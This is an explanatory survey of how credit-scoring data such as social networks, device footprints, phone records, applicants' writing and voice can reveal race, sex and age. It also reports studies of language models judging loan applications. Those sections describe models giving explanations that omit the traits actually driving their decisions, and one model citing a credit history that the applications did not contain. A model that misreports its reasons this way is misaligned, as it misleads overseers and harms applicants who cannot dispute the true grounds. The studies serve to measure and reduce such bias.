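In *Credit Scoring with Social Network Data*, Wei, Yildirim and colleagues (2016) modeled mathematically how a lender should use friends' records if people befriend others of similar creditworthiness. In their model, each person's financial record is noisy, so the lender's best estimate for an applicant combines her own record with those of the people around her, and her direct friends matter most.

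Friends' records can carry a large weight in an applicant's score. If the noise in each record has a variance of 1 on the model's scale, an applicant with one friend, who has no other ties, gets a score that is two-thirds her own record and one-third her friend's. With four such friends, her own record counts for only a third. So if two applicants each have a record of 0 and four such friends, the one whose friends average +0.6 scores +0.4, and the one whose friends average −0.6 scores −0.4.

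Wei and colleagues assumed homophily rather than measuring it. The groups in their model differ in creditworthiness, not in race or sex, so it can't be used to estimate how much a friend-based score reveals about either. The mechanism it describes could still harm a racial group that has weaker credit records on average and whose members mostly befriend each other, because a member with a good record would score lower than an outsider with the same record. In the model, borrowers who know about the scoring may also avoid friends with low scores, which splits the network into smaller and more uniform circles.

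Lenddo reportedly penalized applicants whose Facebook friends repaid late. According to *Web Tracking* (2015), the penalty grew with the closeness of the friendship. Schufa, the largest German credit bureau, wanted to use Facebook, LinkedIn and Twitter to trace connections between people, a practice that EU consumer-credit law now restricts.

Data on what applicants like on Facebook may be more useful to a lender than data on their friends. *Who cares about your Facebook friends?* (De Cnudde, Moeyersoms and colleagues, 2015) analysed 4,985 microfinance loans in the Philippines and compared three kinds of connection between borrowers. "Look-alikes" resemble each other in some way, such as liking the same pages. Friends are connected on Facebook, and "best friends forever" also interact there. Data on best friends predicted repayment better than data on friends in general, but data on look-alikes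 with shared interests predicted it better than either. Adding all the other data to the interest data did not significantly improve the predictions.

A lender could therefore drop the friendship data with almost no loss of accuracy. But the remaining data would still reveal a borrower's group, because likes differ so much by race and sex that people with similar likes tend to belong to the same groups. Judging a borrower by people with similar likes brings back much of the effect of homophily, even without friendship data. The study's abstract reports no test of what the borrowers' likes revealed about their sex, age or religion, so we can only infer this leakage from the American results.

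Lenders can also find look-alikes without social media. *Web Tracking* recounts the case of Kevin Johnson, an American Express customer whose credit limit fell from $10,800 to $3,800 in 2009 after he shopped at Walmart. The company said it cut his limit because many other Walmart customers had trouble repaying.

### Device data at a German retailer

Applicants leave some data just by opening a website. Berg, Burg and colleagues (2018), in *On the Rise of FinTechs*, studied about 270,000 orders from a German online furniture shop that shipped first and billed later, so each order was a short loan. Each order had ten "digital footprint" variables, including the device, the operating system, the email provider and the time of day. Among customers with a credit-bureau score, 0.94% defaulted, but the rate varied a lot with the footprint.

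| Footprint | Default rate | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Android | 1.79% | iOS: 1.07% |
| Yahoo email address | 1.96% | T-Online address: 0.51% |
| Order between midnight and 6 a.m. | 1.97% | Noon to 6 p.m.: 0.89% |
| Customer's name not in the email address | 1.24% | Name in the address: 0.82% |
| Typing error in the email address | 5.09% | No error: 0.88% |

On orders not used to fit the model, the bureau score alone had an AUC of 0.680, the footprint alone 0.688 and the two together 0.728. The footprint worked about as well (0.683) for customers without a bureau score. The correlation between the footprint and the bureau score was only about 0.1, so most of the footprint's information was new to the lender. That information could concern income, carefulness, group membership or a mixture of these. Berg and colleagues favour income and character, and cite research showing that owning an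 Apple mobile device is one of the best predictors of a high income.

They suggested that regulators watch whether digital footprints act as proxies for protected characteristics, but did not test this themselves. Two of their robustness checks are still relevant to the question.

The first check was to refit the model separately for women and men. The footprint's AUC was 0.70 in both groups, the same as for all customers together. When every customer in a group is the same gender, a feature can't improve predictions by revealing gender, so the footprint's power to predict default can't come mainly from distinguishing women from men.

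The other check added the customer's age to the model, along with the month and region of the order. If the footprint had been mostly a proxy for age, its weights should have shrunk, by the omitted-variable formula, but most barely changed. One relevant exception was T-Online, an internet provider whose customers are older and more affluent than average. Without the added controls, a T-Online address lowered the odds of default by about 30% compared with the most common provider, and with them, by about 24%. Part of the address's value to the lender therefore probably came from its link with age, although the month and region controls could also have contributed. The check may understate the role of age, because the model already included the bureau score, and German bureaus may use age and sex in their scores.

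These checks measure how far the model used a proxy, but not how well the ten variables could predict a customer's age or sex. Weak clues add up fastest when they overlap little, as these variables do, apart from device and operating system. The data do not cover race or national origin.

### Call records

*Risk, Data, Alignment* describes a current Kenyan credit score that combines bureau data with phone metadata and text-message logs. The score's makers present it as a way to include young and rural borrowers.

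In *Behavior Revealed in Mobile Phone Usage Predicts Credit Repayment*, Björkegren and Grissen (2017) studied 7,068 customers of a South American phone company. The company had moved them from prepaid plans to monthly bills, which gave each about $30 of credit a month, and 11% defaulted. The phone records included the time, length, location and other party of each call or text, but not its content. Björkegren and Grissen used these records to compute about 5,500 features, such as how regular a person's calls were and how many places the person often called from.

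Among customers with a bureau file, models built on phone records had AUCs of 0.61 to 0.76, compared with 0.51 to 0.57 for models built on bureau data. The phone models did about as well for people without a file. Their advantage shrank when the researchers trained models on earlier customers and tested them on later ones. In that test, the phone models had AUCs of 0.59 to 0.64 and the bureau models 0.55 to 0.58.

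Björkegren and Grissen report how sex and age correlate with repayment, but not how well phone records predict either trait. The correlations were only 0.04 to 0.07, compared with 0.16 for the best single phone feature. Inferring a customer's sex perfectly would have improved a model's repayment predictions only a little, so there was little reason for the model to put weight on proxies for sex. This is reassuring for that one country and product, but it doesn't extend to ethnicity, for which they give no figures.

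Björkegren and Grissen also left out the identities of people's contacts, because they were reluctant to let a person's loan depend on friends. This removes the most direct way for homophily, the tendency to associate with similar people, to reveal an applicant's group. Their method can still use the country of the person called, which could be a clue to national origin. *The Value of Big Data for Credit Scoring* (Óskarsdóttir, Bravo and colleagues, 2020), by contrast, combined phone data with social-network analysis.

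Lending outcomes differ by sex in some places that rely on such scores. *Mindsets and Management* (2025), an interview study of fintech lenders, reports that lenders using machine learning tend to give men more and larger loans, with wider gaps in countries where women are less equal. The interviewees attributed the gaps to demand as well as supply, including women's lower access to digital technology and norms about who handles a household's money. The gaps therefore can't be used to measure proxy leakage in the models.

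### Can a lender just drop the obvious proxies?

A lender could remove the features that reveal an applicant's group and keep the rest if the revealing features were easy to spot and had little to do with repayment. Several features in these studies are hard to recognize as proxies, related to repayment, or both.

| Feature | Link to repayment | Link to a group |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook likes | Predicted repayment better than friendships did (de Cnudde and colleagues) | Strong for race and sex (Kosinski and colleagues) |
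| T-Online email address | Default rate about half the average (Berg and colleagues) | Older customers |
| Phone operating system | Android users defaulted more than iOS users (Berg and colleagues) | Linked to income; no figure for a protected group |
| Regularity of phone use | Strongest single correlation, 0.16 (Björkegren and Grissen) | May reflect salaried work, which *Mindsets and Management* suggests is less common among women in Kenya and India |

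The reply fails most clearly for likes. A lender could delete every openly gay page from its data and leave more than 95% of gay users' records unchanged. It would also have to delete Britney Spears's page and thousands of others that each reveal a little. Once an analyst has compressed the likes into components, the lender can no longer delete individual pages, because each component combines many of them. The lender can exclude likes altogether, but it would lose the data that predicted repayment best in the Philippine study.

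For device data and call records, the reply is harder to judge. Email provider is not an obvious proxy for age, so a lender that looked only for obvious proxies would probably have kept T-Online. But the German and South American results suggest that models gain little from inferring sex, and the German results suggest that they don't gain much from inferring age either. Dropping a few suspicious features might be enough in those cases, but only a direct test could show that. Berg and colleagues had data on the sex of every customer and the age of almost all those with a bureau score, and Björkegren and Grissen also had data on both traits. Either team could have run such a test by training a second model to predict sex or age from the same inputs, as Navya and colleagues later did with Taiwanese card records.

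## What does an applicant's written language reveal?

An applicant's writing can reveal age, sex, religion, education and marital status, and its grammar can hint at race. Removing names and addresses leaves many of these clues in place. Lenders may have such writing from loan descriptions, customer-service chats, emails and social-media posts.

Suppose Ruth sends her lender this chat message: "This is Ruth Kowalski in Toledo. My late husband always looked after the boiler. I should be most grateful for your help and, God willing, will repay you by spring." She puts two spaces after each full stop, as typists once learned to do. The lender could redact the message in stages, but other demographic clues would remain after each stage.

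| After the lender removes | This remains | It suggests that she is |
|---|---|---|
| Her name and town | Her late husband | Widowed and probably older |
| Her husband too | "God willing" and "most grateful" | Religious and perhaps older |
| Those phrases too | "I should be" instead of "I would be" | Older or formally educated |
| Old-fashioned grammar too | Two spaces after each full stop | Used to a typewriter |

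The demographic signals in topic, word choice and grammar survive redaction because the software searches for items such as names and addresses. Topics are spread over ordinary nouns, word choice over synonyms and polite phrases, and grammar over the short words and endings that every sentence needs. A lender can delete a name and still understand the message, but it can change the grammar only by rewriting the sentences. A rewrite that keeps all the facts also keeps the revealing ones, such as an applicant's mention of a late husband.

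### Loan descriptions that predict default

Lenders have a financial reason to keep the text, because it helps predict repayment. *When Words Sweat* (Netzer, Lemaire and Herzenstein, 2019) studied Prosper, an American website where individuals lend to each other. Borrowers could write whatever they liked in a text box. The researchers collected 122,479 loan requests from April 2007 to October 2008 and analysed the 19,446 that were funded. About 35% of those loans defaulted.

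The researchers reduced words to their stems, so that "borrowed" and "borrowing" counted as one, and kept the 1,052 terms that appeared in at least 400 requests. They gave each term a weight, known as tf-idf, that is high when one request uses the term often and few other requests use it at all:

weight = (term's share of the words in the request) × (1 + log(all requests / requests containing the term))

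If "God" makes up 2% of a request and appears in one request in twenty, its weight is 0.02 × (1 + log 20), or about 0.08. A word with the same 2% share that appears in every request gets only 0.02. The researchers added measures of length, spelling mistakes, long words and reading difficulty. They then combined five models (two logistic regressions and three methods based on decision trees) and tested the combination on loans they had not used to train it.

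Predictions from the text alone had an AUC of 0.667, not far below the 0.707 for predictions from financial and demographic data. Using both raised the AUC by 2.64%, to about 0.73. In a simulated portfolio of 1,000 loans of $1,000 each, using the text to help choose loans earned $57,571 more than choosing without it.

Borrowers who defaulted were more likely to write about family, God, hardship and the near future, and to plead for help. Netzer and colleagues illustrate this with two invented requests for $2,000 to repair a roof. One borrower mentions 25 years of marriage and two sons, promises to repay and asks God to bless the lender. The other describes the leak and mentions paying bills on time. Other things being equal, the first borrower is about eight times more likely to default. The writer Seth Stephens-Davidowitz, quoted in the blog post *Predictors of Default*, similarly lists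 "God", "promise" and "hospital" as words used by likely defaulters, and "debt-free", "after-tax" and "graduate" as words used by likely repayers.

Some of these words are also clues to protected traits. A mention of God suggests that the writer is religious, and "married for 25 years" states marital status. A model that lowers scores for mentioning God will lower devout borrowers' scores more often than others', even if the word predicts default because desperate borrowers are more likely to use it.

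Netzer and colleagues partly addressed this problem by asking people to judge each borrower's race, sex and approximate age from profile pictures, then including those judgments in the models. The gain from adding text therefore goes beyond what the pictures revealed about those three traits. It could still come partly from religion or marital status, which the study does not list as control variables.

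A lender couldn't copy this design, because American law bars it from scoring applicants on race or sex. Without those fields, part of the effect of race and sex would show up in the weights on the words, as it did with the prepaid phone contract in the earlier example. The word weights in a lender's model could therefore reflect race and sex more than those in the study did.

### Guessing traits from ordinary text

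Researchers predicted age, sex, education and income from writing long before the current language models, which are programs trained on huge amounts of text to predict the next word. The older methods needed a set of texts by people whose traits were known, but a language model can make these predictions with only an instruction.

*Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (2026) describes the usual test, which uses a template from Staab and colleagues (2024). The tester places a person's text between two pieces of instruction, asks a language model to guess traits such as age, location and sex, and compares the guesses with the truth. According to *Beyond PII* (2025), language models have made such inference more accurate and practical at scale.

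Newer tests more closely resemble an applicant's chat with a lender. In *InferPriv* (2026), the model sees a single outgoing message and makes up to three guesses about the writer's private traits. A guess such as "needs transport" doesn't count. *You Only Anonymize What Is Not Intent-Relevant* (2026) compares guesses before and after software anonymises the text, and instructs the model to use meaning, context and style as well as explicit identifiers. Its list of traits includes age, gender, relationship status and place of birth. American credit law protects the first three, and place of birth is a strong clue to national origin.

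Accuracy on loan applications is hard to estimate from such tests. *Beyond PII* notes a shortage of real-world data for them, and *Position* (2025), a paper on privacy and language models, found that only 5.8% of published work dealt with this kind of indirect inference. Models have inferred patients' race from clinical notes, but those results are only a rough guide, because the notes are longer than most messages to a lender and clinicians write them, not patients.

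### The same content in two dialects

Inference tests measure what a model can infer when prompted, while dialect experiments measure whether it evaluates people differently because of how they write, when the prompt doesn't mention their group.

The experiments adapt the matched-guise test, which Lambert and colleagues introduced in 1960. *Aligning to What?* (2025) describes the original version, in which people heard the same passage in two accents and answered questions about the speakers. Since the content was identical, any difference in the answers had to come from the way it was spoken. (What recorded speech reveals is a separate question.)

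Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, applied the idea to language models, comparing African American English with Standard American English. In African American English, "My sister be helping with the rent" means that she helps regularly. The researchers put a text into a sentence such as "A person who says [text] is ..." and measured how likely the model was to continue with each adjective on a list. If "lazy" has a probability of 0.2% after a text in one dialect and 0.1% after its counterpart in the other, the model associates it twice as strongly with the first. Averaging over many texts shows which adjectives the model associates with each dialect.

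The models attached far more negative adjectives to African American English. The preprint of the study, *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024), reports that these stereotypes were more negative than any human stereotypes about African Americans recorded in experiments. The dialect also affected the models' hypothetical decisions about people. Training on human feedback, which developers use to make models more helpful and less offensive, did not remove the prejudice. It could even widen the gap between what models expressed about Black people when race was named and what they associated with the dialect.

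Later models still show the effect. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) tested 19 models from nine organisations. All 19 rated texts in African American English lower for professional tone (by 0.77 points on average) and rated their writers as less educated (by 0.69 points). All 19 also rated the writers as less hireable, though five of those differences were not statistically significant. African American English has its own consistent grammar, so its features are not mistakes or evidence of poor schooling.

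In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) asked three models to rate 2,019 pairs of tweets on traits such as intelligence and politeness. The tweets in each pair had the same meaning but were in different dialects. The gap in ratings between dialects was larger when the models saw both tweets together, which matters if a lender ranks applicants against each other instead of scoring them one at a time. Additional training to give both versions the same score narrowed the gap for some traits when the model saw one tweet at a time, but the improvement did not hold consistently in side-by-side comparisons.

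One possible cause is the training data. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites estimates that African American English makes up 0.007% to 0.18% of documents in major training sets. It also cites evidence that reward models, which score a language model's answers during training, tend to give higher scores to mainstream English.

None of these dialect tests involved a loan, and dialect is an imperfect proxy for race. Many African Americans use African American English, but not all do, and some other people use it too (*My LLM might Mimic AAE*, 2025). Still, lenders could plausibly use language models for similar rating tasks, turning text into features for an ordinary credit model, much as Sub-K's pilot does with borrowers' conversations. A feature such as "professional tone" would carry the dialect penalty into the credit model, even if that model never received the original text.

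### Language models as loan officers

In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs*, Bowen, Stein and colleagues (2024) used OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo to judge whole loan applications. They took 1,000 real mortgage applications from 2022 and made six versions of each, one for each combination of two races and three credit scores. They asked the model whether to approve each loan and at what interest rate. In further runs, they replaced the stated race with a name or a city.

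Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in the Reasons*, gave four small models two versions of each of 8,373 mortgage applications. One version described a neighbourhood with a large minority population, and the other described a mostly white neighbourhood with a similar relative income. Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, used 1,500 pairs of invented applications that differed only in the applicant's name.

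In *White Men Without Degrees Receive the Lowest Ratings from Large Language Models*, Chupilkin (2026) told 18 models each applicant's race, sex, age, citizenship and education, and asked them to rate a loan application from 0 to 100. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) used up to 2,500 synthetic loan applications and seven models. A language model first proposed traits that might affect decisions, then edited the applications to add or remove each one.

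| Study | What changed | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Bowen and colleagues | Stated race | Approval 8.5 points lower and interest 0.35 points higher for Black applicants |
| Bowen and colleagues | Name | Approval 1.3 points lower and interest 0.10 points higher for Black-sounding names |
| Bowen and colleagues | City | Interest 0.06 points higher in cities with more Black residents; no significant effect on approval |
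| Agarwal and colleagues | Neighbourhood | Denials 0.6 to 12 points higher on average in minority areas, depending on the model |
| Tripathy and Buckmann | Name | No racial gap in approvals |
| Chupilkin | Stated race | Ratings 0.94 points out of 100 higher for Black applicants |
| Arcuschin and colleagues | English proficiency | Approval 2.1 to 4.8 points higher for proficient applicants in three models |
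| Arcuschin and colleagues | Formal tone | Approval 3.3 to 4.4 points higher for formal applications in two models |

An 8.5-point gap is large compared with those in human lending. *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, found that gaps of only one to two points remained in real lenders' denials after accounting for observable risk. Unobserved risk explained at least part of those gaps.

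The gap in Agarwal and colleagues' study reached 20.6 points for one model in Hispanic areas of New York. But their prompts stated the neighbourhood's minority percentage and gave no credit score, so the models had little other information to use. *Social Group Bias in AI Finance* (2025), another mortgage experiment, generally found smaller racial differences in interest rates when models received more financial information. Bowen and colleagues found smaller gaps for applicants with stronger credit.

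Fuller applications could explain why Chupilkin found a small gap, but newer training methods are a more likely reason that it favoured Black applicants. Bowen and colleagues tested models available in April 2024, and Agarwal and colleagues used small models from 2024, while Chupilkin's included much more recent ones. Arcuschin and colleagues also found that the hidden effects of sex and ethnicity favoured women and minorities. Developers may have overcorrected for stated identity, or for names that signal it, without removing the penalties for how people write. That would fit the dialect results, but no single study here compares stated race and dialect in loan decisions.

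For Ruth, age matters more than race. In Bowen and colleagues' test, GPT-4 Turbo approved 70-year-olds 1.6 points less often than 30-year-olds and set their interest rates 0.17 points higher. Chupilkin's models rated "old" loan applicants 0.41 points lower on a 100-point scale.

### Telling the model to be unbiased

Bowen and colleagues repeated their main test with an added instruction to "use no bias". The approval gap disappeared, and the interest-rate gap fell from 0.35 to 0.14 points. An instruction to comply with fair-lending law removed only about 70% of the approval gap and 30% of the interest-rate gap.

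Agarwal and colleagues tried three such instructions with mixed results. Telling Llama 3.1, a model from Meta, to ignore neighbourhood demographics cut its average denial gap from 12.0 to 5.6 points, but telling it to act as a fair-lending examiner raised the gap to 14.1. For Qwen2.5, from the Chinese company Alibaba, an instruction to comply with credit-discrimination law raised the gap from 4.1 to 6.8 points.

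The instructions also changed the reasons that models gave for denials. With the legal instruction, the four models cited the vague reason "Other" significantly more often for minority areas in a total of 35 of 60 comparisons, up from 20 without it. An applicant given that reason has no specific error to dispute, such as a wrong figure for income or debt. The researchers didn't use the prompt format on which most of these models were trained, which may have weakened the instructions. Even so, a lender can't assume that an instruction that worked on GPT-4 Turbo will work on its own model.

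### Inferring a group and acting on it

A model can recognise a group without treating its members differently. Tripathy and Buckmann found no racial gap in decisions by Gemma 3, a Google model, but the names still left a trace in its internal calculations, and the trace grew stronger through most of the model's layers. When the researchers artificially amplified it at certain layers, many decisions flipped. The model had therefore kept information about race that could affect its decisions, although it didn't do so in normal use. (Whether developers can erase such information is a separate problem.)

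*Same Facts, Different Remedy* (Priest, 2026) used language models to rewrite real consumer complaints about financial companies in 36 styles, varying the writer's apparent age, education, social class and type of area. The models were told to preserve every fact. Three systems then decided whether each complainant should get money, some other remedy or nothing.

Older, college-educated and higher-class styles did slightly better, though no gap in monetary awards exceeded half a percentage point in the main test. When Priest asked one of the systems, GPT-4o mini, to guess who had written the complaints, it labelled 96% of the versions "young" and 92% "college", although half imitated older writers and half imitated people without a degree. The model guessed the groups poorly, yet its decisions still varied with the style. So even if a model guesses applicants' groups badly, a lender can't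 conclude that the model's decisions are neutral.

A model's explanations aren't a reliable check either. Arcuschin and colleagues found that explanations cited English proficiency and formal tone each in no more than 30% of the cases where changing that trait reversed the decision. In another case, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, but its explanations mentioned religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision changed. It described the same debt as insurmountable in one version of an application and acceptable in the other. Agarwal and colleagues found that a model adapted for finance cited poor credit history more often in minority areas, although the applications contained no credit history.

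Bowen and colleagues also tested whether GPT-4 Turbo used race when the application contained neither race nor a name. They gave it 1,000 real loans with the borrowers' true credit scores. After they accounted for credit risk, its suggested interest rates showed no racial gap. When they added the borrowers' actual race, a gap appeared. So the model apparently did not infer race from the financial fields in a way that affected its rates. These applications had no free text, so the result doesn't cover a lender that also gives the model emails or chats.

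### Rewriting every application in one style

A lender could try to remove the remaining clues by having a language model rewrite every message in the same plain style before anyone scores it. Priest tested this with 500 complaints, each written in all 36 styles. On a three-step scale of remedies, the rewriting cut GPT-4o mini's education gap by 94% and its social-class gap by 87%. The gaps in the decision whether to pay money shrank less, from 0.63 to 0.14 percentage points for education and from 0.80 to 0.42 for social class. The model stayed about as sensitive to facts that should affect the outcome.

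The rewriting removed differences in grammar better than differences in vocabulary. The assigned style explained 55% of the variation in grammar among versions of the same complaint before rewriting, and 4% afterwards. For vocabulary, the figure fell only from 72% to 32%, so much of the information in word choice survived. These figures may not apply to real applicants, because a language model's imitation of an older or less educated writer is probably more stereotyped than such a person's actual writing.

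The rewriting reversed two of the gaps for Jev, a system that gives a probability for each remedy. Older and college-educated styles did slightly better than others before the rewriting and slightly worse after it. The rewriting also did not make either system's decisions clearly more consistent across versions of the same complaint.

Rewriting can also introduce errors. Priest had two other language models compare a sample of the rewritten complaints with the originals. In 6.5% of cases, at least one model flagged a change that could affect the remedy. A similar error in a loan application could change an income, a date or the amount of a debt, so a lender would have to check each rewrite against the original.

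## What do voice, face and typing data reveal?

A few seconds of speech reveal a person's sex almost perfectly, their accent fairly well and their age only roughly. A photograph shows sex, approximate age and often race. Typing rhythm is a weaker clue to sex and age. A lender can't delete any of these signals the way it deletes a name from a chat message, because they are spread through the whole recording, picture or typing log.

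### How a voice carries sex, age and origin

Suppose Ruth phones her lender instead of sending a message. Her vocal folds, two bands of tissue in the larynx, open and close perhaps 200 times a second, and that rate sets the pitch of her voice. Longer, thicker folds vibrate more slowly, so men's voices are usually lower. The sound then passes through the throat and mouth, which behave roughly like a tube closed at one end. Such a tube strengthens frequencies near

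f = (2k − 1) × c / 4L, for k = 1, 2, 3 and so on

where c is the speed of sound (about 350 metres a second in warm air) and L is the length of the tube. For a tube 17.5 centimetres long, a typical length for a man, the lowest of these resonances is 500 Hz. For one of 14.5 centimetres, typical of a woman, it is about 600 Hz. All the higher resonances shift by the same proportion, so the difference runs through every vowel. Habit adds to anatomy. *Deconstructing demographic bias in speech-based machine learning models for digital health* cites evidence that some men speak at an unnaturally low pitch to match a stereotype.

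Age is harder to detect from a voice. *Vox-Profile* (Feng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports that voices stay fairly constant from about 18 to about 60, when hormonal, physical and health-related changes become more noticeable. Older people also tend to speak more slowly. Accent reflects where people grew up and which language they learned first.

Listeners infer ethnicity mainly from pronunciation and intonation. Purnell, Idsardi and Baugh (1999), in *Perceptual and Phonetic Experiments on American English Dialect Identification*, showed that a single "hello" can be enough to identify a dialect, and that landlords discriminated against callers they had only heard on the telephone. A review of 30 American studies, cited in *Perception in Black and White*, generally found listeners good at identifying a speaker's race. But in *Sounding Black*, where all the speakers were Black, listeners identified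 them as Black only 61% of the time (67% for North American speakers and 45% for British ones).

### What a speaker embedding stores

Software that recognises voices doesn't usually work with pitch and resonances directly. It converts each recording into a speaker embedding, a list of numbers that describes the voice, in four steps:

1. It cuts the recording into overlapping slices, typically 25 milliseconds long, and measures how much energy each slice has in different frequency bands.
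2. A neural network looks for patterns across neighbouring slices.
3. The network combines those patterns over the whole recording, so that a short clip and a long one both produce a list of the same length (often 192 numbers).
4. During training, the developer adjusts the network until recordings of the same person get similar lists and recordings of different people get dissimilar ones.

Sex and accent help distinguish one speaker from another, so training a network to tell speakers apart favors keeping information about both, even without labels for either.

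Researchers find out what an embedding contains by training a small classifier, called a probe, to predict a trait from it. *What Does the Speaker Embedding Encode?* (2025) argues that if the probe succeeds, the embedding must hold the information. The probe should be simple, so that its success reflects what is in the embedding rather than the power of the classifier. *A Large-Scale Probing Analysis of Speaker-Specific Attributes in Self-Supervised Speech Representations* (2025) reports that probes on five embedding models identified the speaker's sex with 99.5% to 100% accuracy.

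Sex survives even when the training uses no information about who is speaking. Olijslager, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026), in *Causally Disentangled Contrastive Learning for Multilingual Speaker Embeddings*, trained a network only to match two altered copies of the same recording. A weighted sum of the resulting numbers still predicted sex with 90% accuracy. That is less impressive than it looks, because 80% of the speakers were men. Age and accent were much fainter. (Whether a lender can remove such information mathematically is a separate question.)

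### How accurately can software guess each trait?

Feng and colleagues adapted large speech models to predict traits from clips of 3 to 15 seconds. Rahman, Larson and Tejedor-Garcia trained classifiers on embeddings of celebrities' voices from YouTube in *Voice Privacy from an Attribute-based Perspective* (2026). They compared the results with a baseline that guesses randomly in proportion to each group's size.

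| Trait | Feng and colleagues | Rahman and colleagues, one clip | Rahman and colleagues, many clips | Baseline for Rahman and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 98% | 99% | 99% | 55% |
| Age, in three bands | 70% | 76% | 83% | 71% |
| Accent | 93% (3 groups), 76% (16 groups) | 64% (29 groups) | 75% | 39% |
| Profession, in six types | Not tested | 53% | 60% | 42% |

For age, always choosing the largest band would have beaten the 76% scored from a single clip, because proportional guessing can score 71% only if one band holds more than 80% of the speakers. The accent figures are also uncertain, because Rahman and colleagues used nationality as a stand-in for accent, and Feng and colleagues warn that speech is not a reliable guide to nationality.

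General-purpose models can also infer personal traits from voice without special training. *HearSay Benchmark* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 language models that accept audio on about 22,000 clips, mostly from public lectures. The nine open models identified the speaker's sex 93% of the time on average. With only a transcript, accuracy fell below random guessing on most traits, so the models were relying on the sound.

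Qwen3-Omni-Flash also guessed the speaker's income category correctly 61% of the time, compared with an average of 26% for the open models. But it got social stratum right only 8% of the time, so its income score may partly reflect a bias towards certain answers. Commercial safeguards varied. OpenAI's GPT-4o-Audio refused 63% of questions about the speaker's sex, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash refused fewer than 2% and was right 94% of the time. A lender that asks such a model to summarise a call may therefore also be revealing the caller's sex to it, whatever the caller talks about.

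### When the transcript is wrong more often for some groups

A lender might try to avoid all this by discarding the audio and scoring only a transcript. But speech-recognition software makes more mistakes for some groups than for others, and those mistakes stay in the transcript. The usual measure is the word error rate:

word error rate = (words replaced + words missed + words added) / words actually spoken

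*Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (Koenecke, Nam and colleagues, 2020) tested systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft. The average error rate was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. The gap was just as large when both groups said identical phrases, so pronunciation contributed to the errors, not only grammar or vocabulary.

Suppose a lender's model looks for a five-word phrase such as "paid every month on time". If each word has a 19% chance of being transcribed wrongly, independently of the others, the whole phrase survives 35% of the time (0.81⁵). If the chance of error is 35% per word, the phrase survives 12% of the time (0.65⁵). Real errors cluster, so both survival rates are probably higher, but the model would still miss more favourable evidence about Black applicants. Transcription errors can also become a proxy. If the model marks applicants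 down for garbled sentences, as a text model might do for spelling mistakes, it penalises the people whose speech the software transcribes least accurately.

Newer speech-recognition systems make fewer errors overall, but still make more for some groups of speakers than for others. In 2025, Feng and colleagues tested an open model on recordings of people reading English aloud. It made significantly fewer errors for North American speakers than for those from the British Isles or elsewhere.

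Such comparisons are easy to get wrong because the groups may differ in recording quality as well as speech. For this reason, *Evaluating Bias in Phoneme-Based Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2026), which examines software that transcribes individual sounds, compares groups only within each dataset. Error rates also depend on the software. Of the two systems tested, WhisperIPA made far more errors than ZIPA for every ethnic group. A lender would need to measure errors on its own calls, which have their own mix of accents and bad phone lines.

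### What voice anonymisation removes and what it leaves

Another option is to disguise callers' voices before anyone analyses them. Voice anonymisation software replaces the speaker's voice with an artificial one and keeps the words. Since 2020, researchers have compared such systems in a competition called the VoicePrivacy Challenge.

The organisers act as an attacker who has the same software and tries to match recordings of known people to the disguised clips. They report the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the setting where the attacker wrongly matches different people as often as it fails to match the same person. The rate is 0% for an attacker who always succeeds and 50% for one who is guessing.

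*The Third VoicePrivacy Challenge* (Tomashenko, Miao and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of the 2024 round. The attacker's error rate was 4.6% on undisguised speech, and six of the 36 submitted systems raised it to 40% or more. The best system reached 49.5% by transcribing the speech and having a synthetic voice read the transcript. These figures overstated the protection. When other teams built stronger attackers, the error rates for four of the leading systems fell to around 20% (the paper gives both "at least" and "less than" 20%).

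The challenge tests whether a system hides who is speaking, which is different from hiding the speaker's demographic group. The 2024 rules also required systems to preserve emotion, partly so that call centres could still analyse it. Rahman and colleagues ran their sex, age and accent classifiers on speech processed by four of the challenge's standard systems.

| Trait | Original speech | After anonymisation | Proportional guessing |
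|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 99% | 47% to 80%, depending on the system | 55% |
| Age | 76% | 31% to 65% | 71% |
| Accent | 64% | 38% to 52% | 39% |

Rahman and colleagues trained their classifiers only on undisguised voices, so their results may overstate how much the better systems remove. A disguise can change how a signal appears in speech without destroying it. In *VoxGuard*, Tsaprazlis, Lertpetchpun and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on speech disguised by B5, one of the same four systems. Rahman and colleagues' classifier had identified sex only 53% of the time on B5, but the retrained classifiers recovered both sex and accent "near-perfectly".

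Tsaprazlis and colleagues give no exact figures for this result, which holds for only one of their two test conditions. They also chose replacement voices with particular attributes for at least part of the experiment, which may have restored some of the signal. Even so, a lender shouldn't assume a trait is gone just because an old classifier no longer finds it.

Voice anonymisation systems differ most in how they treat accent. In *Identity leakage through accent cues in voice anonymisation*, Bakari, Le Blouch and colleagues (2026) used a classifier that recognised 13 English accents with 57% accuracy in original speech. After anonymisation, accuracy fell to 28% with the B4 system, 10% with B3 and 8% with B5, which is about what guessing would achieve. B3 discards much of the accent because it works from a transcription of the sounds. When the researchers modified B4 to use the written text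 too, accuracy fell to 18%. They did not retrain the classifier on anonymised speech, so these figures could understate how much accent information remains.

Voice anonymisation can also protect some groups less than others. In *VoxAnon*, Dufour, Magron and Rouvier (2026) tested anonymisers on equal numbers of male and female speakers, with nearly equal numbers by age, accent and pitch. The remaining gaps in protection mostly followed accent and pitch. With one combination of anonymiser and attacker, the attacker's error rate was 24% for speakers with English accents and 12% for those with American accents, so the Americans were easier to identify. Each accent had only 12 or 13 test speakers, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain.

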